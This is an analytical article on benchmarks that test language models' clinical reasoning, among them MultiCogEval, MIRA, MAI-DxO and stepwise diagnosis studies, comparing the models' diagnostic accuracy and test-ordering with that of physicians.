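Based on these results, the team advises that models with around 10 billion parameters are generally sufficient for answering medical knowledge questions, while diagnosis needs larger ones. The claim about knowledge questions seems generous, because Phi4, with 14 billion parameters, was among the best models of its size and still got about 35% of the MedQA questions wrong.

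### Medical training that didn't carry over

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on material from one field. The eight medical models in the study all began as Llama2 or Llama3, so each model's scores can be compared with those of the model it started from.

Fine-tuning often helped a great deal at the lower levels. The medical model Llama3-Med42-8B scored 46.8 at the low level and 26.2 at the middle level, compared with 38.2 and 11.4 for plain Llama3-8B. On the hospital task it gained 0.7 points, and it was the only one of the eight medical models to beat the model it was fine-tuned from on that task. Llama3-Med42-70B gained 2 points at the low level and 4 at the middle level, but scored 12.4 on the hospital records, compared with 17.8 for plain Llama3-70B.

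Two of the medical models, Meditron-70B and MMed-Llama3-8B, scored 0.32 on the hospital task, which is practically nothing. When the team read the transcripts, they found that these models repeated the instructions back or produced irrelevant text. So the score shows that they couldn't take part in the task, and it is no evidence about how well they would diagnose anyone. (Gemma-7B, a general model, scored 0.33, and the team gives no explanation for that one.)

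The five-level benchmark in *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* showed a similar problem. General models did better on average than medical ones at the top two levels. At the fourth level, this was largely because medical models often failed to answer in the required form. When asked to predict how long a patient would stay in hospital, the medical model BioGPT wrote, "If the patient was male, he was female". At the fifth level, the more likely reason is that general models are better at conversation and at writing longer texts. But some medical models led on tasks that required only a diagnosis.

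The kind of medical text used in training may also matter. For *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?*, researchers trained two small models on equal amounts of either textbook-style material or patient cases, then asked them for the main diagnosis in real hospital records.

| Model | Before training | After textbook-style material | After patient cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 76% | 83% |
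| Llama3.1-8B | 56% | 55% | 72% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the two kinds of material raised the MedQA score almost equally, to 56.3% and 56.4%. If the medical models in MultiCogEval had learned mostly from textbooks, papers and exam questions, that could explain why they improved on exams and not on admissions. The study's test records and some of its patient cases came from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database, so part of the gain could come from getting used to one hospital's notes. Another limitation is that the models didn't have to order any examinations.

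### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Zhou and colleagues compared two reasoning models with models from the same companies that answer directly, pairing R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini with GPT-4o-mini.

R1 gained 9.8 points over V3 at the low level, 23.1 at the middle level and 7.1 at the high level. o3-mini's gains over GPT-4o-mini were 22.3, 26.8 and 1.3. Both gains were largest at the middle level, where more than half of R1's came from the answer existence questions. V3 scored 6.3 on those questions and R1 scored 45.3, which fits the idea that models lose points on this format by answering too quickly.

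This kind of reasoning was especially helpful at the middle level. The team describes it as especially helpful at higher levels in general, which is doubtful for the high level. R1 had the best hospital score of any model in the study, 26.5, which was more than a third better than V3's. But o3-mini, which nearly matched R1 on the exam questions, scored below Llama3-70B on the hospital records. Two pairs of models are too few to say which result is typical.

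### Inside the hospital score

For the best directly answering model in each family, the team also reported the two parts of full-path accuracy separately.

| Model | End-point accuracy | Examination recall | Full-path accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.6 | 30.0 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.2 | 31.8 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.6 | 34.4 | 15.8 |
| Phi4-14B | 39.2 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 38.1 | 38.8 | 18.1 |
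| Gemma2-27B | 33.4 | 27.5 | 10.6 |

(Some of the full-path scores differ by up to 0.6 points from the ones in the paper's main results, which is why Llama3-70B has 17.8 in the first table and 18.1 here.)

DeepSeek-V3 named the right disease in more than half of the cases without a list to choose from. Its score of 19.4 is low mainly because it ordered less than a third of the examinations in the records. Even if it had diagnosed every patient correctly, it would have scored only about 30 without ordering more examinations. Llama3-70B got far fewer diagnoses right but ordered more examinations, and it scored only about a point lower.

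Dividing full-path accuracy by end-point accuracy gives a rough idea of how much a model ordered in the cases it got right. The result is about 36% for DeepSeek-V3, a little above its average of 30%, and about 48% for Llama3-70B. The models ordered somewhat more when they succeeded, perhaps because the extra results helped or only because some patients are easier to work up and to diagnose. Zhou and colleagues take the low recall as a sign that models fail to ask for necessary information. But the prompt told models to order "only when necessary", so these numbers can't show whether a model was careless or following instructions.

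Accuracy also varied a lot between diseases, with a few that models usually recognised and many that they mostly missed. The team suggests that models may struggle with rare diseases, but the benchmark doesn't include truly rare ones.

### Four doctors and 100 questions

To check that the levels get harder, the team gave 100 items from the benchmark to four licensed clinicians with three to eight years of experience. There were 20 items for each of the five kinds of task, and all the exam-based ones came from MedQA. The clinicians got 68.8% right at the low level, 54.2% at the middle level and 23.5% at the high level. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the difficulty of the three levels at 5.0, 6.0 and 7.5 on average.

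Doctors also did worse at each successive level. Comparing them with the models is harder, because the paper does not make clear whether the team corrected the doctors' percentages for guessing. Four people answering 20 questions give 80 answers, so their 68.8% could mean 55 correct answers without the correction or 60 with it. The table describes the figure as the percentage of correct answers, which suggests it is uncorrected. If so, the clinicians' corrected score would be 61, slightly below Llama3-70B's 63.7 on MedQA and well below GPT-4o's 78.3. Their 54.2% at the middle level would then be poor, since two of the three formats there are yes-or-no questions, which guessing gets right half the time.

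The high-level figure is the most interesting one and the least clear, because Zhou and colleagues do not say whether 23.5% is end-point or full-path accuracy. The instructions asked the clinicians to record which types of examination they requested, such as laboratory tests or imaging, and in what order. Examination recall would be difficult to calculate without a list of the individual tests, which suggests that the figure is end-point accuracy. But no whole number of right answers out of 80 gives 23.5%, since 18 would be 22.5% and 19 would be 23.8%, so the calculation must have involved some weighting or a few missing answers.

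If the doctors' figure is full-path accuracy, they did slightly better than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and slightly worse than R1. If it is end-point accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 named the right disease more than twice as often as the doctors, even though they were allowed to give several diagnoses. Twenty cases would be weak evidence for either conclusion.

### Newer models on similar tests

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun of MultiCogEval with 2026 models. But several groups have built similar tests, and their results suggest that models have little room left to improve at the exam-like level and more room at the levels above it.

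*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi-K3, on Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark with three levels. At the first level, models answer multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines. At the second, they answer short cases that state the question and supply everything needed to answer it. At the third, they get a real patient's complete laboratory report without being told what the problem is. Doctors listed the points a good answer should contain, and a model's score is the share of those points it earns. An answer that contains a dangerous error scores zero.

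Models scored 0.975 to 0.997 on the guideline questions, 0.292 to 0.658 on the short cases and 0.182 to 0.447 on the laboratory reports. The weakest model got only seven more of the 319 guideline questions wrong than the strongest. On the laboratory reports, models earned 77% of the points for noticing the relevant findings, but only about 16% of the points for matching them to the right guideline and about 16% of the points for recommending what to do next.

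These scores have a problem similar to the one with examination recall. The prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case, but an answer also had to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, to earn the points for matching. A correct conclusion without a citation therefore lost marks. Zhao and colleagues also point out that their levels don't cover the same medical content, so difficulty alone can't explain the fall in scores. One system, OpenEvidence, did better on the laboratory reports than on the short cases.

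*NPCBench* (2026) covers only nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat behind the nose. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 94.0% on recalling guidelines and 92.5% on applying a single rule, but its precision in planning care for whole cases was 71.9%. Removing the answer options from 71 of the recall questions lowered accuracy by 7.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15.5 for GPT-5.1. This supports the argument behind MultiCogEval's middle level that a list of options reveals part of the answer.

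At the hospital level, the most useful comparison is *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 333 simulated consultations. The model questions a patient played by another language model, orders examinations and records a diagnosis. It passes only if the diagnosis is right, it has asked about every essential topic and it has taken every required action, such as ordering a particular examination. GPT-4o got 66.4% of the diagnoses right and passed 3.9% of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the best of the 31 models, got 90.7% right and passed 29.4%. Most of Opus 5's failures came from required actions that it never took. It completed all of them in only 44.1% of the tasks. GPT-5.3-codex did so in 8.7%, although it diagnosed 84.4% of the patients correctly.

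## What happens when a model must order the examinations itself?

Omissions like those on KlinikeBench only show when a model has to collect its own evidence, as in a simulated admission. The model starts from the patient's history, requests examinations and gets the results from the stored record. In 2024 Hager and colleagues ran an early large study of this kind and found that models did far worse than doctors. By late 2026 two other teams had published systems that beat the doctors in their comparisons. The models had improved a great deal, but the tests and the doctors were also different.

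### Four diseases and 2,400 patients

Hager and colleagues prepared their 2,400 admissions in two versions. In the full-information version, a model received the history, the physical examination, the relevant laboratory results and every report on an abdominal scan, and only had to name the disease. In the other version, it started with only the history. It wrote out its reasoning, requested a physical examination, laboratory tests or imaging, read the results, and repeated these steps until it gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Because the patients were the same, the gap between the two scores shows how much worse the models did when they had to request the information themselves.

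| Model | All information given | Model gathers information |
|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |

These figures are averages over the four diseases, and all three models are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Clinical Camel, a medical model, scored highest with full information (73%) but couldn't be tested on the version where the model must order the examinations itself.

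Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the full-information cases. The team mixed in 20 patients with other conditions, such as a hernia or a urinary tract infection, so that the doctors wouldn't notice that the 80 cases covered only four diseases. Three German residents averaged 87.5%, and an American with 29 years of experience got 92.5%. The models scored 16 to 25 points lower on the same patients. No doctor tried the version without full information, so we don't know whether doctors' scores would have dropped too, or how much of the models' drop of 11 to 13 points comes from the harder task rather than a weakness of the models.

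The appendicitis results made the models look better than they were. Even when the models gathered their own information, they recognised appendicitis in 75% to 82% of patients, but none reached 50% on any of the other three diseases. In 83% of the appendicitis cases, a radiologist had written that the appendix was dilated, enlarged or full of fluid, so a model that requested the scan received a report that almost stated the diagnosis.

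Most of the other errors began with the tests and examinations the models ordered. The team used the clinical guidelines to list the categories of laboratory test required for each disease, such as signs of inflammation or pancreatic enzymes, and accepted any one test from each category. The Boston doctors had covered every category, but no model did so consistently. Open Assistant ordered a pancreatic enzyme test for only 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis, and it diagnosed 44.1% of them correctly. WizardLM requested a physical examination for 63.9% of patients, although the guidelines for all four diseases call for one. Models also often made a diagnosis without requesting an abdominal scan.

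The models then misread some of the results they received. The team gave each model a laboratory result with its normal range and asked whether the result was below, within or above it, which only requires comparing numbers. Open Assistant classified 77.2% of the high results correctly, Llama 2 Chat 50.1% and WizardLM 24.1%.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on the scores. When the researchers asked for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis", WizardLM's score fell by 10.6 points on cholecystitis and Llama 2 Chat's rose by 7.0 on diverticulitis. Changing the order of the physical examination, laboratory results and scans changed Llama 2 Chat's score on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. The best order differed by disease, so a doctor would have needed to guess the diagnosis before choosing the order.

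More information could even lower a model's score. Llama 2 Chat scored 21.6 points higher on pancreatitis when it saw only the history and laboratory results than when it saw everything, and 18.5 points higher on cholecystitis when it saw only the history and scans. A model that ordered few examinations might therefore have done well, provided it ordered the one that mattered. Part of the problem was that these models could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, including instructions, while the relevant information for one patient averaged 2,080 tokens and reached 15,023 in the longest case, so they had to keep summarising as they went.

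These findings describe models from 2023. Current models can take in far more text, and they are unlikely to be held back by difficulty comparing a test result with its reference range. The study's design has lasted, and later teams borrowed it.

### MIRA

MIRA is the closest thing to a rerun with a stronger model. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested it on 574 admissions from the same Boston database. They adapted Hager's data preparation, kept the four abdominal diseases and added pneumonia, urinary tract infection, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and pancreatic cancer. GPT-4o ran the system, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, made its plans. The Decoder noted in *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* that the underlying models were already outdated when the paper came out in June 2026.

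MIRA starts with less information than Hager's models did, only the patient's main complaint as the triage desk recorded it. A second language model plays the patient. It answers questions from the history in the notes, and says it doesn't know when the history doesn't contain the answer. MIRA can order from fixed lists of 246 laboratory tests, 28 urine tests and 176 microbiology tests, and it can request scans and a physical examination. The results come from the first 24 hours of the real stay. MIRA also prescribes medicines, schedules operations and finally admits the patient with a diagnosis. If it hasn't finished after 20 turns of conversation, the program makes it conclude.

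Two groups of doctors in Germany worked through 311 of the cases in the same simulation, using a graphical interface instead of tool calls. One group had four board-certified specialists with 7 to 11 years in practice, and the other had four residents and two specialists.

| | MIRA | Board-certified group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis (311 shared cases) | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
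| Requested a physical examination | 97.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Share of recorded blood tests ordered | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| Share of recorded scans ordered | 55.3% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

MIRA correctly diagnosed about 30 more of the 311 patients than the board-certified doctors did. Pancreatitis contributed most to this lead, with MIRA at 95.2% and the doctors at 78.6%. They differed little on pulmonary embolism and cholecystitis, and not at all on pancreatic cancer. On the full set of 574 patients, MIRA correctly diagnosed 146 of the 148 with appendicitis but only 72.4% of those with pneumonia.

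Open Assistant, the best of Hager's models at gathering information, recognised 44.1% of patients with pancreatitis, while MIRA recognised 92.3%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the cases aren't identical and the team had two physicians remove any that lacked an essential result. But this screening removed only one patient with pancreatitis, so it can't explain a gap of 48 points.

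### What the referees objected to

*Nature* published the anonymous referees' reports and the team's replies with the article, as a Peer Review File. The exchange is unusually useful because several objections led to new experiments.

The first version of the paper compared MIRA only with the mixed group. One of the group's four residents had only just passed the licensing exam, and its two specialists were a radiologist and a cancer and blood specialist. Two referees said this comparison couldn't support the claim that MIRA had beaten physicians. The team replied that Germany has no separate specialty of emergency medicine and that residents staff most of its emergency departments. They then recruited the board-certified group, which scored seven points higher than the mixed group but still finished behind MIRA. This result addresses most of the referees' objection.

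A third referee objected that the task was "optimized for an AI agent not a human". The doctors had to question a chatbot and tick boxes in an interface they didn't know. Another referee asked the team to survey the doctors on how realistic the task felt. The team declined because the doctors' memories would no longer be reliable, and argued that the doctors' success in completing the tasks was a kind of validation. This argument is weak because doctors can complete a clumsy task but perform worse than usual.

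GPT-4o both ran MIRA and graded its answers, which was a further concern because language models may favour answers phrased in their own style. A board-certified physician, who didn't know which answers came from whom, checked 200 of GPT-4o's verdicts on diagnoses and agreed with 193 (96.5%). In the 37 patients with both a MIRA diagnosis and a human one, GPT-4o's verdicts favoured neither, though that is too few patients to rule out a small bias. Even if all seven disputed verdicts had wrongly favoured MIRA, they would explain only about seven points of its ten-point lead over the board-certified doctors, so some real lead would probably remain.

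The scoring of medicines had a worse problem. In the first version, the system matched 94.6% of the medicines patients were already taking, and the doctors matched 5.1%. The doctors had often written "continue home meds", as they would at work, and the rule gave that no credit. The team changed the rule to give it full credit.

The referees also objected that every patient had one of eight diseases and had needed admission. The team answered that these were real patients with their other illnesses intact, some of them on more than 30 medicines, and that neither MIRA nor the doctors saw a list of possible diagnoses. They said they had removed only cases with missing data, not ambiguous ones. But they had also kept only stays in which the emergency department's diagnosis matched the one at discharge. That rule is sensible for a test limited to the first day's results, but it excludes the very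 patients whose illness misled their first doctors, so the benchmark provides no evidence about them.

MIRA ordered half of the recorded blood tests, while the doctors ordered about a third or fewer. One referee called a system that is more accurate only because it tests more "not necessarily intelligent — it is just expensive". The team replied that the extra orders were cheap blood tests, that MIRA did not order more scans than the doctors, and that it still ordered far less than the hospital had. The referee accepted this reply, which shows that MIRA wasn't costly but leaves open whether the doctors would have been as accurate as MIRA if they had ordered the same tests.

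The published paper still has two limitations. The patient's answers come from a summary a doctor wrote afterward, so the simulated patient tells a more orderly story than most people in an emergency department would. Also, because researchers can obtain MIMIC-IV, OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o on some of it. Ferber and colleagues think this is unlikely but acknowledge that their scores could be an upper bound.

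### Putting a price on the orders

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) charged for tests, which neither of the earlier studies did. The Microsoft team turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step encounters. One begins with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils that antibiotics haven't helped. The doctor or model can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to one final diagnosis.

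A language model acts as gatekeeper. It has the whole published case, including the answer, and releases a finding only in response to a specific request, so it gives a result for "complete blood count" but not for "blood work". Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counts as correct, because treatment would be nearly the same as for the true diagnosis. When physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the grading model on five, and in four of those it had been too strict.

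The bill includes $300 for each round of questions, which counts as a visit, and the price that a large American health system listed for each test in 2023. Prices also stand in for things that are harder to measure, such as the discomfort of a biopsy or the wait for a result.

| | Right diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (median 12 years of experience) | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
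| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes a single ordinary model play five doctors who debate each step. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks up to three tests that would best separate them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth vetoes expensive tests of little value, and the last checks the others' work for consistency. With o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, the cheaper setting was about as accurate as o3 alone but cut the bill by about 70%. That is good evidence that o3 alone was ordering many unnecessary tests. The most accurate setting cost almost $4,800 more per patient than the cheaper one and was 5.6 percentage points more accurate.

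The doctors' 20% is low, but the journal published these cases because they were hard, and the doctors were generalists. A hospital would send such patients to specialists or a team.

The peer-reviewed version came out in Science on 22 October 2026. Reuters, in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), reported that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The Korean journalist 박, in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), reported scores of 83% for MAI-DxO, 22% for doctors working without references, and 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and search the internet. The 36% is the fairer comparison, since doctors at work can look things up. No specialists took part in this version either.

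The team also ran the system on emergency admissions, where it got 80% right and the doctors 47%. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) that these cases came from the emergency part of the MIMIC-IV family, and that the best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to the study's own data, much of the improvement came from the stronger underlying models, and the five-doctor arrangement added to it. The estimated cost fell to between a third and a half of the doctors' cost according to IT之家, or of the cost of "existing systems" according to 박.

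Microsoft has also begun a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that the MIMIC records come from. The study will test the system on live cases, but not in a hospital with different practices.

In these studies, competent physicians named the right disease in about 89% of Hager's full-information cases, 78% of MIRA's, 47% of Microsoft's emergency cases and 22% or 36% of the journal cases. A model's accuracy on simulated admissions therefore means little without the score of doctors who worked on the same cases under the same rules.

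### When the hospital never ran the test

Every stored record is missing some examinations. If a model asks for an ultrasound that the Boston doctors never ordered, the simulation still has to reply, and the three teams handled this differently.

When a model requested an examination that wasn't in the record, Hager and colleagues told it that the result wasn't available and asked it to try something else. They reasoned that the database holds everything the hospital collected during the stay, so it must contain everything needed for the diagnosis. That is true for a model that reasons as the Boston doctors did, but one that takes another sound approach to the same diagnosis may need results the hospital never collected.

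In Nori and colleagues' test, the gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available" to requests for findings that the published case didn't include. The researchers dropped this reply after pilot runs. A large share of the requests, from doctors as well as models, were for such findings. The refusals revealed which lines of inquiry departed from the published case, and they discouraged reasonable alternatives. The gatekeeper now invents a result that fits the rest of the case and doesn't mark it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, real and invented, and flagged eight. After discussing those eight, they agreed that none had given away the diagnosis.

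The MIRA team rejected this approach. In their reply to a referee, they argued that inventing a plausible value for a real patient requires a second model that understands how the patient's other diseases and medicines interact. For someone on 26 medicines, they said, a small error could distort every later decision and would be hard to check for. They also thought "N/A" was realistic enough, because laboratory machines break down and samples spoil.

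Answering "N/A" when a test isn't in the record and inventing a result both leak information. A hospital record contains a result only if a doctor thought the test worth running, so whether a model's request for lipase returns a number or "N/A" hints at whether the treating doctors were considering the pancreas. Invented results remove that clue, but the gatekeeper knows the diagnosis and writes results to match it. Real tests sometimes mislead, as when a patient with pancreatitis has a normal amylase, so invented results probably fit the diagnosis a little too well. A review that looked for leaked diagnoses wouldn't have caught that.

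Each team may well have chosen the right rule for its own material. A journal article prints only some of the findings, so answering "Not Available" would block many sensible requests. MIRA's records contain about 36 different blood values from the first day alone, so most routine requests get a real answer and inventing the rest would add less. Until somebody runs one model on the same cases under both rules, a difference of several points between two such benchmarks could come from the rule alone.

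### Four ways to score the orders

The benchmarks also disagree about what counts as ordering well.

| Score | Benchmark | Compared with | What costs marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination recall | MultiCogEval | The hospital's record | Leaving out anything in the record |
| Guideline categories | Hager and colleagues | Clinical guidelines | Ordering nothing from a required category |
| Tversky distance | MIRA | The hospital's record | Leaving things out, and adding things, which counts double |
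| Cost | Nori and colleagues | A price list | Every order |

The Tversky distance measures how far apart two lists are, and it can treat omissions and additions differently. With the weights that Ferber and colleagues chose, it is

distance = 1 − matches / (matches + 2 × additions + omissions)

A distance of 0 means that the two lists are identical, and 1 means that they share nothing. In the invented record with 20 examinations, a model that orders 8 of them and nothing else has a recall of 0.4 and a distance of 1 − 8/(8 + 0 + 12), or 0.6. A second model that orders all 20 and 30 others has a recall of 1 and a distance of 1 − 20/(20 + 60 + 0), or 0.75. The second model is therefore far ahead on recall but behind on Tversky distance.

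Zhou and colleagues' score ignores additions because a missed examination can be far worse than an unneeded one, whereas Ferber and colleagues' score penalizes an addition twice as heavily as an omission to discourage indiscriminate testing. Neither team based its weights on patient outcomes, and each may be right for some examinations. An unneeded sodium test does little harm and an unneeded CT scan does more, but missing a needed CT scan can be fatal.

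Recall ignores extra orders, but the distance from the record counts them. The board-certified doctors ordered more of the recorded scans than MIRA did (61.5% against 55.3%), yet they ended up further from the record (0.628 against 0.508), so they must have requested more scans that the hospital had never done. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the doctors added about one scan for every three in the record, and MIRA about one for every sixteen. MIRA was also closer to the record on blood tests (0.607 against 0.784), mainly because it left out fewer of the recorded tests.

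Scoring by guideline categories avoids a problem with recall and the Tversky distance, which both reward a model for ordering tests that the hospital ran needlessly. A model that orders lipase gets full credit for pancreatic enzymes whether or not the hospital also measured amylase, and routine tests outside the categories don't count. The drawback is that someone has to turn a guideline into a list of required categories for every disease, which is manageable for four diseases but daunting for the 42 in MultiCogEval. The scoring also uses some hindsight, because the required categories depend on a diagnosis that the model hasn't made yet.

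Scoring a model by the cost of its tests requires no reference list, so the model isn't marked wrong for a good order that the treating doctors overlooked. It also counts a scan far more heavily than a blood count, much as a hospital would. Cost has to be reported alongside accuracy, though, because a model can minimize it by ordering nothing, as one setting of MAI-DxO does when it names a disease from the opening summary. Even together, the two measures won't reveal that a model reached the right answer by luck after skipping an essential test. Prices from one American health system are also a poor guide to the balance between cost and accuracy elsewhere.

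Of the four measures, guideline categories, where they exist, seem the best for judging whether a model works safely, with cost as a check on ordering too many examinations. Recall alone is the hardest to defend, as the doctors' results in the MIRA study show.

### How much do doctors order?

The hospital had roughly 36 blood values on file for an average patient. MIRA ordered about 18 of them, the mixed group about 12 (34.6%), and the board-certified doctors about 10 (28.3%). The mixed group's figure was the only human one in the first version of the paper, and the team added the board-certified doctors later.

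The interface explains part of this. Ferber and colleagues left out panels to make the task harder for the model, so the doctors had to tick each value in a complete blood count separately. A busy doctor will tick only the few that matter, while a language model can list 18 tests as easily as 10. Panels, which return many values whether or not anyone wants them, inflate the hospital's figure, as do the tests that staff run on nearly everyone they admit.

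The doctors also weren't treating a patient who might deteriorate, and nobody would hold them responsible for a missed result, so they may have ordered only what they needed to reach a diagnosis. The board-certified group ordered 28.3% of the blood tests and still named the right disease for 78.1% of patients. They might have done better with more tests, since MIRA ordered more and did better, but the study didn't separate the effect of extra tests from the effect of better reasoning.

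Doctors sometimes order many tests. On the journal cases, their tests and visits cost about 24% more per patient than MAI-DxO's in its cheaper setting, and their diagnoses were right far less often. They needed only a few tests when they recognised the likely disease, but otherwise they spent more and still missed it.

These rates make MultiCogEval's hospital scores look less poor. Zhou and colleagues took an examination recall of 27% to 39% as a sign that models fail to ask for what they need, but doctors in the MIRA study ordered 28% to 35% of the recorded blood tests. The comparison is loose, because MultiCogEval covers other diseases and averages over several types of examination. Still, if full-path accuracy were based on blood tests alone, the board-certified doctors' 78.1% correct diagnoses and 28.3% recall would give them about 22 out of 100, below DeepSeek-R1's 26.5.

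## Which steps of clinical reasoning do models do well or badly?

MultiCogEval sorts its tasks by how much thinking they should need. Several newer benchmarks instead follow the order of work in a hospital, and score the first list of possible diagnoses, the choice of examinations, the final diagnosis and the treatment plan separately. The researchers release the case in stages and ask a question after each one, whereas in a simulated admission the model has to request the information. A model that would not have ordered a scan still gets the report, so a wrong answer reflects how it used the evidence rather than a failure to collect it.

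Two papers published in April 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *Science*, researchers reported that OpenAI's o1 beat senior doctors by the widest margin at the start of an emergency visit, when doctors have the least information. In *JAMA Network Open*, another team reported that 21 models were weakest at making the first list of possible diagnoses.

### The first list of diagnoses

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) used 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV. The researchers copied text unchanged from each patient's record at three points. The first was triage, when the record held only what the nurse had written down, such as the main complaint, age and vital signs. The second added the emergency doctor's notes,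 laboratory results and scan reports, and the third added notes from the ward or intensive care unit that admitted the patient.

At each point, o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians (fully trained senior doctors) each listed up to five diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two other attending physicians determined the true diagnosis from each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, then graded the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them. A list counted as a success if it scored 4 or 5, meaning it contained the true diagnosis or something very close. The blinding worked well, since one grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%.

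| | Triage | Emergency doctor's assessment | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded for 51 of the 76 patients, while the two physicians succeeded for 42 and 38. By admission, o1 was only two patients ahead of the better physician.

The later stages are a weaker test than they look. According to the preprint, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the notes included the treating doctors' own "medical decision making" and, at admission, their assessment and plan. Everyone could therefore read another doctor's opinion before giving theirs. Triage is the cleanest comparison, though even there the nurse's data included a presumptive diagnosis. (The word "superhuman" did not survive into the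 *Science* version, which also dropped three of the preprint's 79 cases.)

Only two physicians took part, and they specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. Before discussion, the graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was a second opinion on the diagnosis, with no real-time decisions or patient care. Brodeur and colleagues say much the same and call the experiment a proof of concept.

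In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested models including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4 on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work with online teaching cases. Each vignette covers differential diagnosis, examinations, final diagnosis and management, in that order, with some miscellaneous questions along the way. The models had to select every option that applied. Their failure rates were highest on differential diagnosis, often above 80%.

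That figure sounds worse than it is, because a model fails a question if it misses one right option or adds one wrong one. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, it will get all ten right with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, and fail the other 80% of such questions. The team also reports accuracy, which must give part marks, since the models averaged between 81% and 90% on it over all the questions. Differential diagnosis was still the weakest step by accuracy, but the gaps were much smaller, at 8 points below the choice of examinations and 21 points below the final diagnosis.

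Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, where a doctor would keep several possibilities open. Their failure rate can't show this, because it doesn't distinguish a list of possibilities that is too short from one that is too long.

On another benchmark, models also did worst at the start. *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) split 1,238 of MedQA's American questions into steps that follow the sections of a hospital record, from the history to the physical examination, laboratory results and scans. For each step, physicians wrote or checked a list of the conditions to suspect at that point. The paper scored models with F1, which combines the share of the model's diagnoses that were on the list with the share of the list that the model named. A perfect score is 1.

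| Model | First scored step | Second step | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

Part of the early weakness may come from the marking. Early in a case the right answer is often vague, and ASCENT gives no credit for an answer that is more specific or broader than the listed one. If the list has "respiratory disorder", a model that names a particular lung disease is marked wrong. R1 may also have had an advantage, because it drafted the answers for 558 of the questions, and the reviewers left 57% of those drafts unchanged.

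Choi and colleagues say that doctors, unlike the models, pick up early clues easily, but they didn't test any doctors. In Boston, the attending physicians were right at triage only about half the time. Everybody does worse with less information, so a low early score is a sign of weakness in a model only if doctors score higher on the same cases.

One of Brodeur's smaller experiments tested how complete a model's list of diagnoses was and compared it with doctors' lists. The team gave o1-preview, an early version of o1, the opening information from 18 teaching cases and counted how many of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses it listed. These are diseases a doctor must consider because overlooking them could be disastrous. The median share was 92%, which was not significantly higher than the share for GPT-4, attending physicians or residents, though an experiment with only 18 cases could easily have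 missed a moderate lead.

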